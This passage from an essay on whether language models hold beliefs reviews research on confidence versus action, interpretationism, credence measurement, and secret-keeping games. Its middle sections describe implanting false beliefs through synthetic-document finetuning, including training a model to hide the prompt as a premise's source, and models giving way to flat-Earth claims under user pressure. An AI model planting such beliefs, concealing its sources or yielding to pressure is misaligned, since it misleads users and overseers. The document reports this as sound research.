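Other researchers have found that LLMs often act against the confidence they express. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven LLMs how likely various future events were, then offered them bets at the odds of a prediction market. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet against it if the market gives it 80%, because by the model's own estimate the market price is too high. No model chose the side favoured by its stated confidence in more than 79% of cases, and OpenAI's models often chose the wrong side more than half the time.

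Most of the models had bet correctly on a fair coin, so they could do the calculation when they knew the probability. Seeing the market's odds might have changed their estimates, but a model that moves from 70% towards the market's 80% should make a smaller bet on the same side, and has no reason to switch sides unless its estimate passes 80%. One possible explanation is that the models sometimes bet on the outcome they thought more likely and ignored the price.

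Pal and colleagues also gave the models a search tool for answering trivia questions. The models tended to use it more when they were less confident, but the relationship was usually moderate and sometimes close to zero. When a user said an answer was wrong, the models were somewhat more likely to defend it if they had been confident in it.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, including Wilder, 2026) used a stricter test that does not assume any particular goals. It requires a model's stated belief to be *sufficient*, meaning that once an observer knows it, the model's decision reveals nothing more about the outcome. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them. If, across many such pairs, the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often, the model's decisions contain information about the patients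 that its stated probability leaves out. The stated probability then can't be the whole of the belief the model acts on.

The stated probability failed this test in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks, though by different amounts. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1. The models also usually became more inclined towards a positive diagnosis as their stated probability rose, with one clear exception.

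Most of this is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results. They inferred *z* from many answers and, in their main analysis, fitted a separate threshold for each question, so a model that always requires excessive odds can still be highly predictable, just as a thermometer that reads three degrees too high still tracks the temperature. Pal and colleagues compared stated confidence directly with the correct bet, so they would count some of these systematic distortions as inconsistency. They also tested older models, the strongest of which were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yamin and colleagues' statistical test can detect a small leak of information, while Smolin and Wilder report how much one number predicts despite such leaks.

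Findings differ on whether more capable models are more coherent. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. A model's consistency correlated moderately with its success at the task (0.51 on average) but only weakly with how well its confidence matched its accuracy (0.17). Smolin and Wilder's stronger models would have to be tested in the same prediction markets to determine whether the difference comes from the models or the task.

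Two other studies differ on whether models act on their stated confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about whether to take on work were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models gave useful estimates of their confidence but kept answering when the penalty for a mistake made it better to abstain. The second result might reflect a strong tendency to answer rather than a lack of belief. A student may likewise guess on an exam despite a penalty for wrong answers, knowing that it is a guess.

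### Breaking the rules of probability

Beliefs can guide action even when they break the rules of probability. Suppose a model estimates that half of a group of patients have high blood sugar, that 30% of those have diabetes, and that 10% of the others do. For a patient whose blood sugar isn't given, its estimate of the probability of diabetes should be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. Yamin and colleagues found that LLMs broke this rule by a wider margin than an ordinary statistical predictor did. The models that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this one. Zhu and Griffiths had already reported in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) that LLMs depart from the rules of probability systematically, in ways that resemble human errors.

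Bayes' theorem gives a rule for changing a probability in response to evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E)

If a disease has a 10% probability and a symptom is three times as common among the ill as among the healthy, seeing the symptom should raise the probability to 25%. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for LLMs to update on evidence. Some produced nearly correct updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and the rules of thumb often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately. Correct reasoning from inaccurate probabilities can give a worse answer than a rough rule that has worked before.

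Coherence also depends on the model's size and on whether its answers come from a single conversation. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable base models came closer to Bayesian updating. Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found that larger models were better at inferring the hidden structure behind a series of observations, but did not reliably make better predictions from it. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models often broke the rules of probability across separate conversations, although the stronger ones were mostly coherent within a single conversation. A model that can read its earlier answers can make later ones agree with them. That can't explain Smolin and Wilder's main results, because their prompts did not include the model's answers to the other questions.

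These failures do not conflict with the finding that one number predicts 16 answers. All 16 questions concern the same claim, so a model could have a steady estimate for each of several claims even if those estimates were inconsistent with each other. People's estimates are sometimes inconsistent too. Many people will say that a detailed scenario is more probable than one of its parts.

### Dennett's argument for interpretationism

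Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that a rational pattern of beliefs and desires predicts well enough. If they are right, Smolin and Wilder's results are close to direct evidence of belief, though Smolin and Wilder don't take a position on what belief is.

Dennett gives his best-known argument for the view in his 1981 essay "True Believers". He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders shares, they can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But if they never think of the broker as wanting to buy, they miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Dennett thinks this pattern is as real as the physical particles, and that an ascription of belief is true if it describes the pattern correctly. The argument is persuasive against the idea that a complete physical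 description would make beliefs superfluous. Critics accept that the pattern is real but think there is more to belief than the pattern.

The pattern in Smolin and Wilder's experiment is that a model with a *z* of 0.4 tends to act at a threshold of 1/3, however the prompt expresses the threshold. Someone who traced every calculation in the network but missed this pattern would be in the same position as the Martians.

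Interpretationism requires more than predictable behaviour. A program that always recommends screening is perfectly predictable, but its recommendations are no evidence of what it takes to be true. In a blog post, Wilder argues that the behaviour has to be predictable as that of an at least roughly rational agent. Without this restriction, an observer could explain any behaviour by inventing strange enough beliefs and desires. Wilder admits that this requirement is frustrating, since neither people nor models fully meet any standard of rationality. It also leaves no sharp line between systems with beliefs and systems without them.

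Under the theory, an interpreter has to ascribe beliefs and desires together, but the experiment tests beliefs better than desires because most of the decisions came with instructions about what to aim for. The results therefore support ascribing to a model an estimate and a tendency to follow instructions, but they are little evidence of what it would pursue without instructions.

### Blockhead

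Ned Block published the classic objection to treating beliefs as patterns in behaviour in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation in English of up to an hour. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as the people who wrote the entries, but it would do no thinking. Philosophers now call it Blockhead. If Block is right, two systems can behave identically although only one has a mind, so no pattern in behaviour is sufficient for belief.

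Blockhead would pass Smolin and Wilder's test if the people who wrote its entries had consistent opinions about the patients. One *z* per patient would then predict all 16 of Blockhead's answers about that patient, but the estimates would belong to the people who wrote the entries.

Dennett and others reply that nobody could build Blockhead, because there are far more possible conversations than particles in the observable universe. Any real system that converses this flexibly must work out its replies in a way that needs less storage. This makes behaviour good evidence of internal organisation, but it doesn't fully answer Block. Interpretationism is a theory of what belief is, so a machine that is possible only in principle can still be a counterexample.

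An interpretationist can either accept that Blockhead has beliefs, which most people find implausible, or add a requirement about how a system produces its behaviour. The second option gives up the purely behavioural version of the theory, but it would not exclude LLMs for the reason it excludes Blockhead. They answer questions about new Werewolf games that no table could list in advance, and interventions on their activations have shown that they use internal states to produce their answers. Anyone who accepts Block's argument still needs this kind of evidence as well as a good fit between *z* and the answers.

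### Too many believers

DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes beliefs to systems that plainly lack them. Someone could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to find the dust in a flat, or the chess computer Deep Blue's by saying that it knows how to play. These explanations make sense of the behaviour, but DeVita thinks they misdescribe what is going on and imply that the machine has a psychology like a person's.

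Dennett's answer to cases like this is that attributing beliefs to something must improve our predictions of its behaviour. He pointed out that we could describe a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already. A vacuum cleaner is a little more complicated, so describing it in terms of beliefs may sometimes be convenient, but a simple account of its sensors and motors usually predicts as much.

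Smolin and Wilder's test is harder to pass than a test of whether a story makes sense, because the same estimate has to predict reports, medical decisions and bets, including answers to kinds of question that weren't used to fit it. Even so, a short program could pass the medical part by calculating a risk from the patient's age and weight and comparing it with the threshold or odds given in the question. An interpretationist could say that this program has a very limited sort of belief about kidney disease, or could require success across a much wider range of situations. The second answer seems better, but it implies that three domains with yes-or-no unknowns are a narrow basis for ascribing beliefs to LLMs in general.

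*z* also has more than one interpretation. It might be the model's own estimate of whether the patient is ill, or its estimate of what a typical doctor would say. The same ambiguity affects truth probes. The two estimates would differ on questions where the model has good evidence that doctors are usually wrong. If its reports then matched what doctors would say while its bets matched the evidence, a single value of *z* could no longer account for both.

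Chalmers proposes a compromise called quasi-interpretivism. A system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour is interpretable as that of a believer, which leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs. DeVita objects that such explanations are psychological in name only and may overlook what is distinctive about the machine. He would instead describe a belief-like state as a link from a query, through a base of information, to an output with a degree of certainty attached. This avoids the loaded word "belief", but it doesn't connect the degree of certainty with what the system will do, a connection Smolin and Wilder relied on to predict choices from estimates.

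### Three ways to measure a credence

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that when researchers say a model is 75% confident, they usually mean to describe a real internal state that helps to cause the model's behaviour, as a person's confidence does. They could instead mean only that the number helps to predict the model's choices. Keeling and Street find it plausible that LLMs have such internal states but consider the evidence inconclusive, and they doubt that any of the three usual methods measures them.

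The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that one report can't be a direct reading of the model's credence, because the software picks each token partly at random and the model might have said 60% or 90% instead. This is a good reason not to equate the credence with the report, but a weaker reason to distrust the report as evidence, since a noisy measurement can still be useful. For Smolin and Wilder's best models, one report predicted the other answers almost as well as all the other evidence did.

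Another method is to ask the same question many times. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, researchers infer a credence of about 95%. But the proportion depends on settings that the user chooses. The most important is temperature, *T*, which controls how the model's scores for tokens become probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

If "Yes" scores one point more than "No" and these are the only options, "Yes" has a probability of 73% at temperature *T* = 1, 88% at *T* = 0.5 and 62% at *T* = 2. A user could therefore make the model look more or less confident by changing *T*, without changing anything it has learned. Keeling and Street suggest using *T* = 1, the usual value in training, and letting the software choose from all the tokens. They still see no reason why how often a model gives an answer should match a credence. In people,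 the two often differ. Someone who is 60% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia will probably answer "Canberra" every time.

The last method reads a credence from the probabilities of tokens. Since different tokens can begin the same answer, researchers can add up the probabilities of "Yes", "Sure" and "Absolutely", but some of the remaining probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". They can correct for this by considering only agreement and disagreement:

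credence = P(agree) / [P(agree) + P(disagree)]

If agreement has a probability of 0.6 and disagreement 0.2, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. But suppose "Probably" has a probability of 0.15. That answer also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine its 15% with the 60% for "Yes". "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can also give different results, though they mean the same thing.

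Smolin and Wilder's method avoids some of these problems because it treats every answer as an imperfect sign of the credence, *z*, much as a psychologist infers intelligence from many test questions. The scale of *z* is still partly a choice. Smolin and Wilder set it so that the average probability a model would report for a case equals *z*. If a model's reports were always too high, its *z* would be too high as well, and the error would show up only as strange decision thresholds.

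### Deriving credences from token probabilities

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are more optimistic about token probabilities, but they first ask whether a model has any beliefs to measure. They think belief differs from other representations in its standard of correctness. For example, being false is enough to make someone's belief that they are the head chef of a French restaurant defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining the same thing when it is false.

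The internal states of a base model seem to lack this standard, since their function is to help predict text. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a false but simple picture of the world might serve that function better than a true one, in which case the false picture would be working as it should. Posttraining that rewards truthful answers can supply the standard, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can make a model's states represent the world. But even if those states represent the world well, they might not be beliefs.

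For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose the *Minimal Assent Connection*, which links a model's credence, or strength of belief, to its assent and derives that credence entirely from next-token probabilities. This assigns credences to every model on the same basis, without relying on what the model reports about itself. Any such account has to address Keeling and Street's example of two wordings that give different results. Its defenders could say that the fault lies in the model rather than the measurement, since a rational believer would be equally confident however someone phrased the question.

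That reply requires that standards of rationality apply to the model. Hofweber and colleagues contrast a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, with a toaster, which is neither rational nor irrational. They conclude that standards of coherence apply to some language models and not to others. On their view, the base models that came closer to Bayesian updating as they grew would not be closer to having beliefs for that reason, unless something else, such as carefully selected training text, had made truth a standard for their states. An interpretationist would count the same improvement in favour of the models having beliefs if it made their behaviour easier to predict.

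## Implanted false facts, and how stable a model's beliefs are

Another way to study belief is to give a model a new belief and see what else changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models on thousands of invented documents that treated a false claim as common knowledge, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model trained this way will say 450°F when asked, but it might only be repeating a sentence. If it believes the claim, it should also use 450°F when it writes software for a smart oven, and stand by the number when a user objects.

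### How to implant a claim

The researchers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A false claim on its own leaves a lot open. Suppose that gravity followed an inverse cube law,

F = Gm₁m₂ / r³

so that doubling the distance between two bodies cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. Would a year still last 365 days? The description has to settle questions like this, or the documents will contradict each other.

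A language model then writes about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that fit the description, each around 500 tokens long. The researchers train the target model to predict the text of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model doesn't bring up the claim in every conversation. They call this synthetic document finetuning. It changes the model's weights, so the claim persists in later conversations without being restated. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B as the target, and each copy was trained on one claim.

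Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on more varied documents, but they used the claim much less when reasoning about indirectly related topics. A model's answer to a direct question is therefore a poor guide to how well the claim is connected to the rest of what it has learned.

### Editing one fact at a time

Earlier methods changed single facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such methods treat a layer's weight matrix *W* as a store that returns a value for each key. Slocum and colleagues tried a later version called AlphaEdit, which looks for a change Δ that satisfies, at least approximately,

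(W + Δ)k = v and ΔK = 0

Here *k* is the activation pattern for the subject ("the Eiffel Tower"), *v* is the pattern that leads to the new answer ("Rome"), and the columns of *K* are patterns from other text, which the edit should leave alone.

To apply AlphaEdit to a whole story, they split the story into single-sentence claims and edited each claim into the model. The edited models often picked up one consequence of the story and missed the rest, and more edits per claim did not help. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding the missing details makes the activation pattern that the edit has to target less distinct. AlphaEdit works best when the subject and the answer are both short, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. Even so, a belief has to be able to change related beliefs and decisions. A person who came to think that the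 Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also change their mind about the Paris skyline and about where to book a hotel.

### One claim and its consequences

In one of the invented stories, financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Dr. Elena Marconi discovers this in 2018, brain scans at Stanford explain it, and a Swiss hedge fund uses it to improve its predictions by 23%.

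Slocum and colleagues report how the model used the story in three tasks. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, it proposed adding a model of the Fibonacci effect and cited Marconi. When asked whether a master's programme in finance should require more psychology and neuroscience or more quantitative methods, it recommended psychology and neuroscience, partly because of the brain scans. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of programmes that combine psychology with finance, it gave a figure of $66 million and named the discovery as one reason for the programmes' growth.

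The curriculum answer is the clearest case of the model using a belief, because the model had to combine the claim about traders with an assumption about what finance students need to learn. The trading task is weaker evidence, because the question already included the observation that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentages. The revenue estimate involves too many guesses for the total to mean much.

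A model given the same story in its system prompt (the text a developer places before a conversation) also used it in all three tasks. Across the study's 24 claims, both methods led models to apply the false claim in related tasks, except that neither worked well for the most absurd claims in practical tasks. A model's use of a claim in new reasoning therefore doesn't show whether the model believes the claim or has been told to accept it as a premise.

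Implanted claims don't always spread this far. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly about these subjects, but not their behaviour on practical tasks. Training on politically slanted conversations did affect behaviour. The difference may be that it is hard to build a trading algorithm without some view about traders, while a model can do many tasks without any view about factory farming.

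### Resistance to challenge

A model can keep asserting a false claim implanted by training even when challenged in a way that makes it reject the same claim given in a prompt. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to say that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. They then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to common sense and what it actually believed. It still said that the amendment had passed, whereas the model with the story in its prompt said that voters had rejected it. When asked to find the falsehood in a text that repeated the story, the trained model objected only to a detail about a six-week abortion ban and again concluded that the amendment had passed.

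Another language model also argued against the implanted claims over four turns, and the trained models usually defended them. Longer reasoning made little difference. When the researchers had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. The last column of the table is from a separate test, in which researchers trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements.

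| Kind of claim | Example | When challenged | Probes looking for falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Assad's forces crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Usually kept | Missed all of them |
| Recent event within the training data | The Kansas amendment passed | Usually kept | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually kept | Detected them |
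| Absurd claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often given up | Detected them |

The top row makes the method look better than it is, because the true events were surprising and the original model often favoured the false version before any training. More generally, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted how well training would work, with an R² of nearly 0.6 on most measures. Absurd claims also needed more documents. For example, one claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that code reviewers obey. The model agreed with it in 80% of answers to open questions after training on 40,000 different documents, but in only 50% after training on 2,000 repeated ones.

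We would expect this if a model's beliefs supported each other. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with almost everything in a physics textbook, while a false result for one vote in Kansas conflicts with a few news reports. The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Detailed evidence moved the models much more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned the true story, many of them dropped the implanted claim, as a believer might in response to evidence. But when the search returned the false story, the original model, which had not been trained on it, often accepted it. Models seem to give a lot of weight to whatever a search returns, so this test is weak evidence of how firmly they held the claim beforehand.

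### Internal likeness to true statements

Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes trained on general knowledge to the models' activations. For all but the most absurd claims, the probes tended to classify the implanted statement as true and the real fact as false. But they did the same when the false story was only in the prompt, even though models prompted this way stopped asserting it when challenged. This fits the suspicion, raised by the statement about Frodo, that truth probes detect whether a statement is correct in context rather than whether the model believes it.

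The stricter probes in the table used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, into which the researchers had implanted 20 false and 20 true claims. They included the true claims so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising material from synthetic documents. The probes still detected most of the falsehoods, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved them. The researchers found that one probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and partly on features for what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents described their claims as surprising far more often than web pages do, and the probe may have detected that. This would not show disbelief, since a person can also remember that a fact surprised them and still believe it.

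A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), looked for signs of disbelief in another way. It used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations from a model's middle layers into the words they make the model more likely to produce later, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These words came up often when the original model processed a false claim. After the model was trained on documents about the claim, they largely disappeared for that claim but still came up for other false claims.

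### A belief for as long as the prompt lasts

Implanting false claims with synthetic documents normally requires a new round of training for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on documents about false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tags, and then tested it on new claims. An answer passed only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model passed 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after training on 10,000.

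The lens also showed few words for falsehood in these models, but the beliefs were weaker than those from separate training. The models abandoned the implanted beliefs more often when a user asked whether they were sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. They remained better, however, at telling real things from invented ones. Models trained on a single claim became much worse at this, for example when asked whether Hogwarts was real or fictional. Implanting one false belief can therefore impair unrelated judgements.

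Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes. This qualification matters most for a version of the model that they also rewarded for not citing the prompt. That version passed their tests more often, but a model can learn to hide the source of a premise without coming to believe it. The lens partly guards against this, because it reads activations that the reward did not directly target. Even so, a state that lasts only as long as a line is in the prompt is unlike most human beliefs, which people keep after forgetting where they learned them.

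### Giving up that the Earth is round

People hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Someone who thinks a friend lives in Germany will change their mind if they hear that the friend has moved, but would not give up 2 + 2 = 4 after losing an argument about it. The philosopher W. V. Quine pictured beliefs as a web in which revising a central belief would force changes in many others. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that inquiry depends on some certainties, such as "I have hands", which are therefore not normally open to doubt.

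Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models protect beliefs of this kind. They tried to talk 16 models into five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that evolution is false, that 2 + 2 = 5 and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They gave no evidence for any of these claims. Instead they used four kinds of pressure over as many as 20 turns:

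- *Relational*: the user asks the model to trust a friend over anonymous training texts.
- *Epistemic*: the user argues that the model only repeats patterns in its data and so knows nothing.
- *Concession*: the user takes something the model has admitted and demands that it apply the same standard to the disputed claim.
- *Meta-argumentative*: the user describes how the model argues and accuses it of evading commitment.

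Eight models from October 2025 or earlier all gave way, typically after three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough for every one. DeepSeek Reasoner wrote that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". Some of the eight models the researchers tested in February 2026 resisted relational pressure. The supplement to the paper's first version reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 held out on all five claims. In the revised paper, Sokol and colleagues report that these models also gave way after the user got them to admit that they could not validate their own reasoning and then criticised how they argued.

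The result is less dramatic than it sounds. A model counted as giving way if it did so in just one of five conversations, and the paper does not report how often this happened. Giving way included suspending judgement as well as endorsing the falsehood. A philosophy student who can't refute a sceptic might also suspend judgement about arithmetic during a seminar, yet still rely on it afterwards to add up a bill. One of the scripted messages told the model to state the falsehood without caveats, so some models may only have been following an instruction. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but they acknowledge that a model could be playing along without its answers showing it.

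The tests used for implanted claims could help here. After a model has conceded that the Earth is flat, researchers could ask it to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago and see whether it still treats the Earth as a globe. GPT-4o went on to describe ships receding across a level sea, but that could just as well be storytelling. Sokol and colleagues suggest checking next whether a probe's reading changes when the model concedes.

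Their results also make belief depth harder to measure. Training on synthetic documents produced false beliefs that survived a four-turn debate, while models without that training abandoned their correct answer about the shape of the Earth under longer and stranger pressure. A challenge can show that an implanted belief is shallow only if beliefs from ordinary training would survive it.

Newer models' beliefs may be even more stable. OpenAI has reported training GPT-5 to flatter users less, and Anthropic has described training data for Claude Opus 4.7 meant to reduce giving in when users push back. Sokol and colleagues argue that, however a model was trained to resist, what matters is whether its resistance extends to new arguments and claims. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models were no more consistent in sticking to their own answers.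 Further training on code and mathematics improved this consistency but also led to more logical failures.

### The norm of truth

Many philosophers agree with Hofweber and colleagues that a false belief is defective, and take this norm of truth to be part of what makes a state a belief. The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman uses this idea to argue that, on some widely accepted views, LLMs cannot have beliefs or intentions because of their structure.

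Hernandez Flowerman distinguishes three kinds of view. Some philosophers deny that belief has any norm. "Mere constitutivists" accept one, but only in a trivial or conceptual sense, much as it is part of the concept of a bachelor that bachelors are unmarried. "Normativists" think the norm is more substantial, for example that people really ought to believe only what is true. The argument concludes that LLMs cannot have beliefs if either constitutivism or normativism is right. One way to spell out such an argument is this:

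1. A state is a belief only if a norm of truth governs it.
2. A norm of truth governs a state only if the system can treat the state's being false as a reason to revise it.
3. LLMs are built to produce probable text, so they cannot do this.
4. Therefore, LLMs have no beliefs.

As it stands, the third premise comes close to the redescription fallacy. Defenders of LLMs can also follow Hofweber and colleagues in replying that posttraining for accuracy supplies a standard of truth. A defender of the argument can answer that an outside standard is not enough, since engineers also test thermometers for accuracy, and a thermometer can't treat its own error as a reason for anything.

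The experiments with invented documents offer evidence on both sides. In one, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Training still implanted all but the absurd claims about as well as it did without the warning. Yet when asked directly, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy. Their ability to recognise a falsehood did not determine what they learned from it, as the third premise would predict.

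In another version, the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the false claims were true. Once the instructions were gone, the model did not assert the claims. Pretending and asserting therefore affected the model differently, and the norm of truth is partly supposed to mark that kind of difference. Models can also correct themselves within a conversation when they find a contradiction. The third premise seems more plausible for how models learn from documents than for how they reason.

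Defenders of LLMs can also argue that people who believe things against the evidence are still believers, so a model's lapses can't disqualify it. Human irrationality does show that a believer need not satisfy the norm, so a high error rate alone would not prove the argument's conclusion. But it doesn't show that the norm applies to LLMs, because an irrational person breaks a norm that a toaster, for example, isn't subject to at all. Whether the norm applies to LLMs depends on the second premise. Some normativists might require even more than that premise does, such as responsibility for one's beliefs, which no test of stability could establish.

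### How much instability a believer can show

A belief can be too stable, as when someone learns that their friend has moved away from Germany but goes on thinking that the friend lives there. The psychological research that Sokol and colleagues cite suggests that people often err in this way, inventing excuses to protect a core belief even when they recognise evidence against it. The models in their study instead gave up beliefs too easily. None of them admitted that it couldn't answer the argument and kept the belief anyway. Sokol and colleagues expect that people would do this more often, but they did not test anyone with the same script.

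In judging whether a model has a belief, how much else changes with its answer matters more than how often the answer changes. If a model says that the Earth is flat but still plans flights around a globe, it most likely said something it does not believe. If its flight plans change too, it has changed its mind for a bad reason. This is irrational, but the model still has a belief about the Earth's shape. It is harder to attribute a belief to the model if its answers, plans and calculations vary independently of each other, because no single belief then explains what it does.

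The model trained on the inverse cube law is a borderline case. It uses the law in calculations but rejects it when looking for errors, so its behaviour is predictable, but no single opinion about gravity explains all of it. A dispositionalist can say that the model partly believes the law. A representationalist would ask whether one internal state produces both responses or two separate states compete. Without pressure, most claims in these studies were more stable than this model's acceptance of the law. So were the best models' estimates in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, which didn't pressure the models to change their answers.

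## A game of twenty questions, and which entity would hold the beliefs

Someone who says that "the model" believes something might mean the trained weights, one conversation, or the helpful character the chatbot presents. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the difficulty with twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions.

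Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and the chatbot replies that it has one in mind. In answer to the user's questions, it says that the object is not alive, is smaller than a microwave oven, belongs in a kitchen and is made of metal. The user gives up, and the chatbot says it was a spoon. The user then regenerates the last reply, and this time the chatbot says it was a whisk, which also fits all four answers.

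### Why the object changes

An LLM computes each reply from the text so far. When the user gives up, that text contains four answers but no object. The model might give "spoon" a probability of 0.5, "whisk" 0.2 and "fork" 0.1, with the rest spread thinly over other objects. Regenerating the reply deletes the named object and draws again from the same probabilities, so two draws would name the same object only about 30% of the time (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Shanahan and colleagues describe the remaining objects as being "in superposition", with each answer ruling some of them out. They argue that if the chatbot had really thought of an object at the start, the object could not change.

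A model that names the same object every time may not have chosen one either, because it may just have a favourite. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a test that allows for favourites. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model settles on a number before the question and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying "yes" must satisfy

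P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Eleven of the models had totals below 0.05, which means they answered "no" for nearly every number. Three had totals between 0.98 and 1.2, but a model that answered "yes" at random one time in ten would also get a total of 1. One of the three, a version of GPT-4o, had a total of 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with 20.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer up to 250 questions comparing its secret object with other things, such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a fixed object, but when they told the model what its object was at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still avoided contradicting itself in only 27.5% of games. Most of the contradictions must therefore have had another cause.

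### Hidden reasoning and later models

Shanahan and colleagues noted that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a monologue hidden from the user. Reasoning models write such text before they reply, but chat software usually discards it after each turn. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of discarding it in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Four open models each chose a secret word, and a program guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate. A model passed if it said "yes" only to the word it had revealed in the first branch. The models passed 2% to 12% of the time when the software discarded their reasoning, and 82% to 98% of the time when the software kept it.

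Baldelli and colleagues report the same failure in commercial chatbots running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models may do better, but the result will depend on both the model and what the software keeps.

They also offer a proof that no system can keep a consistent secret if it relies only on the visible conversation. If two words fit the conversation so far, such a system must give each possible reply the same probability whichever word is the secret. The proof assumes that the secret could differ while the conversation stayed the same. A model whose activations always settled on "spoon" after a certain opening would be consistent without private notes.

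LLMs can hold an unwritten word in this way for a short time. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line and steered the line towards that ending. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined 21 versions of a Gemma model, each trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. In 17 of them, training had produced a new cluster of activations whose four closest words included the secret. However, training had fixed these words in advance, so the models did not have to choose one during a conversation.

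A chatbot's statement that it has an object in mind can therefore be false. The chatbot could still have beliefs, because most beliefs are not arbitrary choices. A user who asks for the capital of Australia and regenerates the answer will keep getting "Canberra". Shanahan and colleagues themselves use regeneration to distinguish answers that a chatbot makes up, which vary widely, from answers based on information in its weights, which vary little.

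### Four candidates

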